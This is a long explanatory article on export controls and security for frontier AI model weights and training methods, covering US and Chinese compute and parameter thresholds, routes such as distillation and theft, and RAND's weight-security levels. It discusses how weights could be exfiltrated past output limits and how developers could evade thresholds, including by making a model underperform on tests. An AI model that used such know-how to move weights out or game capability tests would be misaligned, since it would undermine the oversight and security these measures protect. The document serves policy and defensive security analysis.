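# Controls on the transfer and acquisition of frontier AI model weights and training methods

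## What is controlled, who is bound, and how weights and methods spread

Controls on frontier AI are the laws, licences, contracts and security measures that governments and companies use to try to keep the most capable AI models, and the knowledge of how to train them, away from people who should not have them. "Frontier" means the most capable models at a given moment, so what is controlled changes as the field advances. Most of the legal controls come from export control law, which states created to govern trade in weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The United States first extended export controls to AI models in January 2025, and China proposed wide restrictions of its own in October 2026.

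### Weights and training methods

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use goods, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule describes how developers make a model. Engineers first design the arrangement of the operations, called the architecture, and write it as code. At this point the program's output is close to meaningless. The engineers then feed the program large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm scores the output and repeatedly adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts.

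A model's weights are stored as a file. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. For present purposes, parameters are the same as weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model immediately, without the developer's help or permission. They can also train it further, for instance to weaken the refusals the developer built in. But they can't get the next version from the file, so their copy becomes outdated.

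A training method is the know-how for producing a model: algorithms, recipes for selecting and mixing data, settings, training code, and the experience of staff who have seen training runs fail and know why. Someone who acquires a method still needs chips, data and probably months of work before they have a model to run, but they can then build more. The difference between having a model's weights and having the method is roughly the difference between owning a jet engine and knowing how to make one, except that weights cost almost nothing to copy.

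The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights because it considered them scarcer than basic architectures and supporting code, which are often public or easier for a competitor to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. The rule therefore controlled the advanced chips that training requires and the finished weights, but not methods. That reasoning is sound for architecture and basic code but weaker for data recipes and training settings, which developers can keep secret and which a rival with plenty of its own chips might value more than a copy of a model that will be out of date in a year.

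### Who owes a duty, and the vocabulary of export control

These controls can bind two kinds of party. A possessor is a developer or state that holds a controlled model or method and must not pass it on. An acquirer is a person, company or state that seeks one and must not obtain it. Export law falls mostly on possessors, since the sender is the one who needs permission. A foreign cloud company that lawfully receives a copy of some weights becomes a possessor too. Conditions on sales of other goods can also create a duty not to pass on weights. The National Law Review describes an American rule of January 2026 that allows sales of certain advanced chips to China only if the cloud companies receiving them promise not to transfer model weights trained on those chips.

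Export law applies to "items", which means goods, software and technology. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The Research Foundation for SUNY's *Export Control Definitions*, guidance for staff of New York's state university system, lists even unpublished research findings among the items a university might export.

Suppose a developer in California sends a model's weights to a data centre in Ireland. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so uploading the weights counts. If the Irish data centre sends the copy on to Brazil, that is a re-export, and BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* extends American jurisdiction to it as long as the item remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules BIS enforces. If the copy stays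 in Ireland but passes to a different company there, that is an in-country transfer. A change of purpose alone may also count as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS treated a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one this way in a November 2026 rule on chips, even though the hardware has not moved.

A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign national who is also in the United States. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples, and explains that under the EAR the release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The definition leaves out object code, the compiled form of software that a machine runs. A company can therefore let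 a foreign employee use a finished program without a licence but may need one to explain how it works. Weights are hard to classify this way because people run them like a finished program but also study and modify them. In 2025 BIS classed them as technology, indicated by the E in their control list number, ECCN 4E091.

A licence is government permission for a particular transfer to a particular end user (the party that will finally use the item), usually for a stated end use. BIS can attach security conditions to a licence, waive the licence requirement for whole groups of recipients, or announce in advance that it will normally refuse applications.

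None of these terms clearly covers a customer who uses a model over the internet but never receives a copy. Whether that counts as a transfer is one of the main disputes in the field.

### Five routes by which a capability spreads

The most direct route is a copy of the weights, which might get out through a thief, a careless insider, a buyer or a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought this risk was greater than the one it already faced with chips. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, but smugglers have to move every shipment separately. Once weights have leaked, anyone can copy them and send them anywhere. BIS saw some risk even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls.

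Know-how spreads through people and documents. An engineer who changes employers without taking any files may still remember which approach worked, which can spare the new employer many failed experiments. A developer can lock up documents, restrict briefings and seek licences for foreign staff, but it can do little about what departing staff remember.

In distillation, the acquirer asks someone else's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model learns to imitate the original in the areas the questions covered, and the acquirer never needs access to the weights. People call distillation adversarial when it is done at scale, by deception and against the provider's terms. The provider can watch for suspicious accounts and cut them off, but it can't withhold answers from everyone because they are the product it sells.

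Weights and methods also spread through open publication. A developer may post a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", or its researchers may publish a method in a paper. The National Law Review reports that Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have more than a billion downloads and form the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, is also built on Qwen.

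Finally, another developer may work out a method independently. Woodward and Rogoyski recall an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which said that the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental prevented one from overtaking another. Their own figures suggest that few developers could rediscover a frontier method and put it to use, because the cost of training at the leading edge grows two to three and a half times each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. But those few include developers in both countries, and each government worries most about the other country.

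| Route | Which duty can reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Both | The possessor can guard the file and refuse to send it; the acquirer can refrain from stealing, buying or accepting it |
| Know-how in people or documents | Both, in part | Rules can cover files, briefings and recruitment, but hardly what a person remembers |
| Distillation from outputs | Both, but mainly the acquirer's | The possessor can police accounts but has to keep selling outputs |
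| Open publication | The possessor's, and only before release | Afterwards anyone can take a copy without asking |
| Independent rediscovery | Neither | Nobody transfers anything |

The "neither" in the last row assumes that the acquirer has promised only not to take a model or method from somebody else. A broader promise would also cover building one, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons undertake not to receive or manufacture them. A similar promise for AI would demand far more of a state than a promise not to steal.

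A company can also combine these routes. It might start from an open-weight model, improve it with answers from a closed one, and hire two or three people who know how the closed one was built. Blocking one route makes the others more valuable, so a control that looks strict on paper may mostly push companies toward them.

### Three aims that call for different controls

People who favour controls have different aims, but many want to prevent misuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited a US intelligence community assessment that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. For preventing misuse, a model's absolute capability matters more than its rank. A terrorist group needs only a model that is good enough for its purpose, and that model will still be good enough after better ones appear. Controls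 must therefore last for years and apply to everyone, including citizens. They must also address open publication and remote use, since a criminal can do harm through an ordinary subscription.

Others want to keep a national lead, so they value a delay of several months even if the rival eventually reaches the same capability. Controls for this purpose can target a short list of countries and treat allies generously. They must protect methods at least as carefully as weights, because a lead is largely the ability to build the next model first. This aim is compatible with serving paying customers abroad. BIS expected American developers to need overseas data centres to serve them, and its 2025 rule put no new restriction on using models through applications or programming interfaces.

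The remaining aim is to sustain a slower pace of development. If some developers or states agree to slow down, a leak of weights or methods lets an outsider catch up with little effort, and the participants lose their reason to wait. Controls that serve this aim have to bind the leader as well as the followers. They are also the most vulnerable to independent rediscovery, because a pause gives everyone outside it more time to work. In 2025, BIS had the more modest aim of gaining time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safety measures, before the most advanced weights spread around the world. That would slow the spread of models without slowing their development.

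Governments can easily justify a control by one aim and draft it for another. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was ostensibly a response to the danger of cyber-attacks, but it required licences only for foreign persons, so it did not apply to American criminals.

### The case for openness

The main argument against controls is that openness spreads benefits and scrutiny, and that controls sacrifice both. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded much of the point about benefits, writing that the world could not realise the full value of advanced AI unless vetted organisations abroad could get chips or models in quantity, since they may find uses that American firms would miss. It also exempted open-weight models from its control, so the rule applied only to developers who already kept their weights private.

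The other argument for open-weight models is that they reduce dependence on foreign developers, since nobody can switch off a model that a hospital or a ministry has already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them as one hedge for states without a frontier developer of their own. At the G7 summit in June 2026, according to the National Law Review, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that an American power to cut off access overnight would also hurt American AI companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had made a similar complaint about the 2025 rule, which he describes in ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* as a message to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. This and similar complaints in 2025 concerned limits on chips far more than limits on weights, so they support the case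 for open models only indirectly.

One argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can then probe a model for faults without asking its developer. Models can also be tested without being published. British and American government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights, and compared the model with closed American models whose safeguards were off for the test. Publication adds testers whom no company or government selected, but any dangerous ability they find is already in every copy that people have downloaded.

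In the test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the open model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on about 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. On these results, open releases were still spreading a weaker capability than the one governments most wanted to contain, although Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap is narrowing.

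### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

The American control on model weights remained in US regulations for 22 months, but companies never had to comply with it. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* covers the decision not to enforce it, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) covers its formal removal.

- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the first export control on AI model weights.
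- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule, two days before compliance falls due.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department tells Anthropic to obtain licences before foreign persons use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.
- **1 July 2026:** Access to Fable returns with extra safeguards, while Mythos stays limited to approved US institutions.
- **16 October 2026:** China proposes a revised list of prohibited and restricted technology exports, with 23 AI entries.
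- **19 November 2026:** A new BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect and removes the 2025 control on weights.

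## Deciding which models fall under a control

An export manager can't comply with a rule about "the most advanced models" without a test for which models need a licence. Drafters have tried counting the arithmetic used in training (the training compute), counting the parameters in the finished model, measuring what the model can do or where it ranks, and naming specific models. They care about capability because it is the source of the harm or of a country's lead. But capability is hard to establish before a model exists, so drafters often use compute or size as a stand-in.

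| Test | Who can check it | How early it is known | How a developer can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer exactly, its cloud provider roughly, outsiders by estimate | Before training, from the planned budget | Stop just short of the line, leave later training out of the count, or train more efficiently |
| Parameter count | Anyone who holds the file | At the design stage | Choose a size just under the line |
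| Capability or rank | Testers with good access to the model; anyone can read a published ranking | After training | Make the model do badly on tests, or keep it off the rankings |
| Naming the model | Anyone who has read the order | Once officials know about the model | Release a successor that the order does not cover |

A developer decides a model's size and training compute when it plans the training run, so it can tighten security or apply for a licence months before there are any weights to steal. Compute is harder for outsiders to estimate. China Telecom trained its open-weight model Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei chips, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). To estimate total compute from that number, outsiders also need to know how long the chips ran and how much of their capacity did useful work. They can get the parameter count from the published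 file, but for a closed model they would have to rely on the developer for that too.

Capability tests measure the right thing, but they come late, when copies of the weights may already be in several data centres. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task when given a plain instruction but succeed with better tools, and a developer who would prefer to avoid the control has little reason to look for those tools.

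Naming specific models in an order suits an emergency because it requires no calculation, as when the Commerce Department named two Anthropic models in June 2026. But officials can only name models they know about, and an order that names one company's models doesn't cover an equally capable model from a competitor.

### The American test of 2025

ECCN 4E091, the American entry that BIS never enforced, started from compute. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as "more than" 10^26, while Faegre Drinker (2025) gives it as "10^26 or more". No training run is likely to land exactly on the threshold, so this difference matters less than two definitions that Faegre Drinker explains.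 "Parameters" meant any value the model learned during training, and "operations" included later training such as fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data. Without the second definition, a developer could have stopped the main run at 9 x 10^25 operations and called the rest fine-tuning to stay under the threshold.

BIS then excluded two groups of models. The first was open-weight models, because American export rules do not cover published technology. The second was closed models weaker than the best open one, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. BIS (2025) defined this second group by training operations, excluding any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one that matched the most advanced published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".

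This exclusion can raise the control's effective threshold as open models improve. The threshold is 10^26 operations or the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever is higher. If matching the best open model takes 6 x 10^25 operations, the exclusion has no effect, because closed models of that size are already below 10^26. If someone then publishes a model that takes 3 x 10^26 operations to match, every closed model trained with less than that is released from the control the same day. The publisher could be in any country, so a Chinese company, for example, could have lifted the American control on those models by publishing its own model's weights.

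The wording works as intended only if compute and capability rise together. Suppose an efficient developer publishes a strong model trained with 2 x 10^25 operations, while a less efficient one uses 1.2 x 10^26 to train a weaker closed model. Read literally, the rule still controls the weaker model, because training it took more operations than training the open one. By October 2026, a case like this had become a practical possibility. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 x 10^25 operations, and most of China's leading developers publish their weights.

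The National Law Review explains that a company unsure of its position could classify its own model, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS to confirm that the exclusion applied. The terms of the exclusion were open to argument, however, because BIS wrote "aggregate" of benchmarks in one provision and "average" in another, and named no benchmarks in either. BIS did not treat the 10^26 threshold as permanent. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as the line at which the controls would "initially" apply.

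### The tests in the Chinese draft

The Chinese draft catalogue uses the same compute figure and adds other ways for a model to qualify. ChinaTalk lists three thresholds for large models: at least 10^26 operations, at least two trillion parameters, or capability at a "global leading" level, which a note in the draft defines as being in the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists models trained on important Chinese data, as a separate category from those that meet the technical thresholds. In Chinese law, "important data" means data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest.

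Press accounts don't make clear whether a model must meet all three thresholds or only one. Shivam, following the South China Morning Post, joins them with "and", which is ambiguous. The notice from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), gives no thresholds in its main text and leaves the technical scope to an annex. ChinaTalk, whose writers spent three days on the draft regulations, says that exceeding any one of the three is enough. That reading is much more plausible. By Epoch AI's estimates, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, so a rule that required all three would have covered none of them. If one threshold is enough, a small, mediocre model could fall under the control solely because of the data its developer trained it on.

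The two-trillion-parameter line already catches four Chinese models, by ChinaTalk's count: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Kimi K3 was the largest open model in the world at its release, according to *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) on 人民网, the People's Daily website. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had nothing above the line, but each had a model near or above one trillion parameters, so their next releases might cross the line or stop just short of it. ChinaTalk points out that developers choose the parameter count, and that a model with two trillion parameters does not differ in any important way from one with 1.9 trillion.

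Rank is the loosest of the Chinese tests. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, which may rank models on overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or number of calls worldwide. It doesn't name a ranking body. Rankings disagree with one another, and a top-ten place on any single measure might be enough, so a cheap, popular model could qualify on the number of calls alone. A developer also can't know its model's rank in advance, because the rank depends on what competitors release. A top-ten rule can also miss a dangerous model in eleventh place, so it does little for a government worried about misuse.

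Exporters have to judge for themselves whether the interim registration scheme accompanying the draft covers their technology, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, as ChinaTalk notes.

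### Calculating the compute

The usual estimate of training compute is a short multiplication:

compute = 6 x active parameters x training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Active parameters are those the model uses to process each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. About two of these (one multiplication and one addition) are used to make the model's prediction, and about four to calculate how to adjust the weights.

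Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 x 10^11 x 3 x 10^13, or 1.8 x 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens takes six times as much compute, or 1.08 x 10^26 operations, which puts the model just inside the control.

The formula covers the main training run. A developer then usually trains the model further, for instance by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and the American definition counts those operations too. A model that finishes its main run at 9.5 x 10^25 operations can therefore cross the threshold weeks later.

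In the examples so far, every parameter is active for every token. Many large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks called experts. A small routing component sends each token to only a few of them, and the others add nothing to the compute for that token. Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, but unwire.hk reports that only 17 billion are active for each token.

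A model can therefore meet the parameter test but not the compute test. Under the naming convention of its developer, Alibaba, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens (a figure assumed here for illustration), the compute would be 6 x 95 billion x 40 trillion, or about 2.3 x 10^25 operations. The model would be over the Chinese size line but at less than a quarter of the compute line. To reach 10^26 operations with 95 billion active parameters, Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens. If all its parameters are active, the 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example meets the compute test with only 15% of the parameters that the size test requires.

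ChinaTalk argues that compute understates the power of mixture-of-experts models, and that total parameters track the Chinese frontier much better because Chinese developers are short of chips and favour this design. That seems right for Chinese models in 2026, but total parameters are a poor general measure of capability, because a developer can add experts with little extra compute and train them badly. To cover both models trained with a lot of compute and capable mixture-of-experts models trained with less, a drafter needs a control that applies when a model exceeds either a compute threshold or a parameter threshold.

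### Why a fixed compute line decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, through better data, architectures and training settings. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 x 10^25 after one year and 1.1 x 10^25, one ninth of the original, after two. The smaller model in the worked example, trained with 1.8 x 10^25 operations, would then be as capable as a model trained with 1.6 x 10^26 operations two years earlier. The earlier model was clearly inside the control, but the new one would be outside it.

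The threefold figure is close to an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That range matters a great deal to a regulator. After two years, the compute needed for the same performance would be about one eighth of the original on the central estimate, but between about one twenty-eighth and just under a third across the interval. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, which is quite different from the ability to find software flaws or plan an experiment.

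Later work casts doubt on the idea that algorithms improve at a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) traced most of the gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so they concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If so, a compute threshold may become outdated quickly near the frontier but slowly for models that a small group could afford to train. Neither study captures the gains from letting a finished model work longer on each question, which raises capability without adding training compute.

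Rising spending has the opposite effect, bringing more models over a fixed threshold, including some that are nowhere near the best. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) observed in its 2025 rule that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models several-fold each year. The same threshold can therefore become too strict for protecting a lead and too lax for preventing misuse. A government should raise it as the frontier advances if it wants to protect a lead, or lower it as dangerous capabilities require less compute if it is worried about misuse. Each reduction brings in smaller companies and, eventually, universities. The 2025 rule provided for automatic adjustment only upwards, through the exclusion tied to open models. BIS would have had to amend the rule to lower the threshold below 10^26 operations.

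### Fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled descendants

People often modify models, and a definition written for the original may not fit the modified version. Fine-tuning, the simplest case, may take less than a thousandth of the original compute. If a rule counted only the new operations, anyone could remove a model from control by fine-tuning it briefly. Counting the operations over the model's whole history prevents this, and the American definition of "operations" suggested this approach. BIS also added a note that foreign-made models covered by its rule remained covered after fine-tuning, quantisation "or other techniques".

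Under a cumulative count, a small company that adapts a large open model would have to include all the operations used to train the original. BIS therefore looked at the added training. According to the National Law Review, a model derived from an open one could come under control only if the extra operations exceeded 2.5 x 10^25 or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If that open model took 4 x 10^25 operations, a quarter is 10^25, so the fixed figure applies. If it took 2 x 10^26, the allowance rises to 5 x 10^25. The rule is generous to ordinary users, and probably had to be. But a well-funded developer could add nearly 2.5 x 10^25 operations of secret training, more than the largest Chinese runs in Epoch AI's estimates, and keep the improved weights outside the control.

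Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and needs almost no new training. A rule that counts only the training done in the last step would therefore miss merged models. The drafter has to specify which of the original models, or parents, matter, and the safest choice is to control a merged model if any of its parents was controlled. This will sometimes cover a model that contains very little of the controlled one, so the holder needs a way to show that the merged model is weak.

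Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits, which shrinks the file but doesn't change the parameter count. Pruning removes parameters, so a model with 2.1 trillion can fall below a two-trillion threshold while keeping most of its ability. Pruning doesn't change the amount of compute used to train the original, and a compute test still applies if the rule counts that total for compressed copies. China's commerce ministry is more permissive about small versions. In answers that IT之家 reprinted, it said the large-model control doesn't cover lightweight deployment on users' own devices. Many such versions are much weaker than the originals, but the exemption depends on where the model runs, and the models that fit on a laptop get better every year.

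Distilled models are the hardest to cover, since they don't reuse the original model's weights. A distilled model may be a tenth of the original's size and need little training of its own, so it can fall outside both a compute test and a parameter test while keeping much of the original's skill. A drafter could count the operations used to train the original toward the distilled model's total. But nearly every new model has learned from some of the AI-written text on the internet, so the rule would need a minimum, such as deliberate training on a large volume of one model's answers. Such training is difficult to prove from the finished weights, and investigators would probably need account records from the original model's provider.

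A capability test doesn't depend on a model's ancestry, which is the best argument for keeping one in the definition even though it comes late. A workable rule could use compute and size as early triggers, presume that every descendant of a controlled model is also controlled, and let the holder rebut that presumption with independent tests. Distilled models whose origin nobody can prove would be controlled if they scored above the threshold on the same tests. The tests would have to measure the dangerous ability directly, because a model distilled for one skill can do badly on a general benchmark.

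## Keeping weights secure inside the developer

A definition of controlled models tells exporters when to apply for a licence, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying a model out of the developer's data centre. The thief also avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

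Restricting access to a model can also make it a more attractive target for theft. In testimony on China's motives for stealing AI technology, Lohn (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available for others to try, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Export controls therefore depend on the developer's security and may also increase the demands on it.

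### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could obtain a developer's weights. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker a system could probably keep out. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it aims to stop | Main measures it adds |
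|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access limits and logs, basic encryption, a second login factor |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, an outside security review |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, approval by two people |
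| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, encryption during use |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Complete network isolation, very strict limits on suppliers, supervised access for everyone |

At SL2, the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to other servers inside the company. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at this level. At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access, either as an employee or through an employee's stolen account. At SL4, the developer also stops relying on software at the critical points, because a state agency may know of flaws that nobody else has found. RAND suspected that ordinary cloud services could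 not meet SL4, and judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed. Layers against one kind of attack don't make up for a gap elsewhere, so a developer with excellent encryption but no staff vetting is still exposed to bribery.

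The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed guesses about what would work. RAND offered the levels for calibrating plans and said they were not a compliance standard.

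### Later revisions of the scale

The main revision so far is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier developers to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting because a developer can't add these quickly.

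Thiergart and colleagues' design puts model development on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the few systems that need to read them directly. Each enclave stays in one building, and anything too large for its narrow outgoing connection has to leave on an encrypted physical device. They acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which developers short of space or electricity may want to do.

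RAND tried to cover models that serve the public over the internet, whereas Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research and would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. Isolation is much easier for such a developer to accept, but it offers little to a company whose best model is also its main product.

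RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the scale from weights to methods. It identifies 44 ways to attack a developer's methods and proposes five matching levels. A developer can gather its weights in a few places, but its methods are spread through code, messages and people's heads. An outsider may learn a method from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Fewer copies, fewer people and two approvals

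The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights. Each copy is another target for theft, and a forgotten one on a weak server can expose the weights even if all the others are well protected. For SL3, RAND recommends a small number of centrally managed copies. It would let at most 20 people make new copies, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 100 run their own code on them under an output limit.

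Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. This limit would burden researchers who are used to copying a model to their own machine for a short experiment and would have to wait for a shared system instead. The SL5 draft's lead author said in the talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer could detect a failure of this control if a routine scan found weights in an unapproved place or an access log contained a name that should not be there.

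Requiring approval by two people stops a single dishonest employee or an outsider with one stolen account, but not two employees working together. Anthropic says in its February 2026 Risk Report that a second employee must approve requests to access its weights and that staff with special cloud privileges have to log in again every hour. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code guarding the weights takes effect, so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices can't propose and approve a change overnight.

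Requiring a second person's approval causes delay, which matters most when something breaks and an engineer wants to fix it at once. Developers are therefore tempted to build an emergency override, which staff can end up using to bypass the control. Warning signs in the approval records would be changes that went through without a second person's approval, or colleagues who approve each other's requests within seconds.

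### Hardened interfaces and encryption during use

Most researchers need to use a model's weights but don't need a copy of the file. With a hardened interface, they send requests to a small, carefully reviewed program that runs the model and returns only the result. For a public service, the program can take in text and return text. For further training, RAND suggests two narrow functions that let trusted researchers adjust the model's behaviour without reading its weights.

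Reviewers have to consider what a function would reveal over a million calls, not just one, because small disclosures can add up to the whole model. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so they don't work with RAND's interfaces. Researchers who use those tools would have to work on an isolated network, in a room where electronic devices aren't allowed. The developer might detect a leaking interface if it noticed an unusual number of repeated requests, or if its own testers rebuilt part of the weights.

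Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing is a way to protect them during use. The chip keeps the decryption key in a sealed area, decrypts the weights there, and runs only code that the developer has checked and signed, so someone who controls the rest of the server still can't read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although in 2024 the technology was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips.

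Confidential computing still had serious gaps in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of the protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks on the chip. Researchers lose flexibility because every new piece of code needs approval before it can run near the weights. A failure could also be hard to see, because a chip can report that it is running the wrong code but may not detect a physical attack its designers never planned for. The ten notable controls in Anthropic's February report do not include confidential computing.

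### What a limit on outbound data buys

Weights are large and most legitimate outputs are small, so a developer can restrict how fast data leaves the place where it keeps the weights. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up about one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the connection to the outside world carries at most one gigabyte an hour, copying all the weights out takes at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

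That figure is based on stealing the whole file at its stored size. RAND warns that a thief may need less, because a model often works well after compression to four bits (half a byte) per parameter, and even a quarter of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model might provide dangerous abilities. It advises planning as if the useful part were a tenth of the stored size or less.

| What the thief needs | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte an hour |
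|---|---|---|
| All the weights at one byte each | 1,000 GB | 42 days |
| All the weights at four bits each | 500 GB | 21 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit weights | 125 GB | 5 days |
| A tenth of the stored size | 100 GB | 4 days |

The calculation also assumes that the limit applies to all connections combined and that nobody can switch it off. If ten data centres each hold a copy and have their own limit, a thief who gets into all of them can take a different tenth from each and have the full terabyte in about four days. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. And the 42 days help only if someone notices the theft and cuts the connection within that time.

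A cap of one gigabyte an hour gives the developer time to detect a theft, but the cap has to be far lower to make the theft impractical. For SL4, RAND suggests a ceiling of about 5% of the size of the weights per year, which is 50 gigabytes for this model. One gigabyte an hour comes to 8,760 gigabytes a year, about 175 times as much. Under the stricter cap, taking even a tenth of the weights would take two years.

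But customers use the same connection. At roughly four bytes of text per token, one gigabyte an hour is enough to send uncompressed answers to about 1,000 people at once, at 70 tokens a second each. The 5% cap would be enough for about six people. These figures help explain why the experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others said they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate work.

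Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing more data inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's long intermediate reasoning and sending out only the answer. They accept that a developer needs other controls if the model is not much larger than the outputs it has to send. Small but capable models are the hardest to protect this way. A model with 100 billion parameters at four bits each takes up 50 gigabytes, which could be sent out in about two days at one gigabyte an hour.

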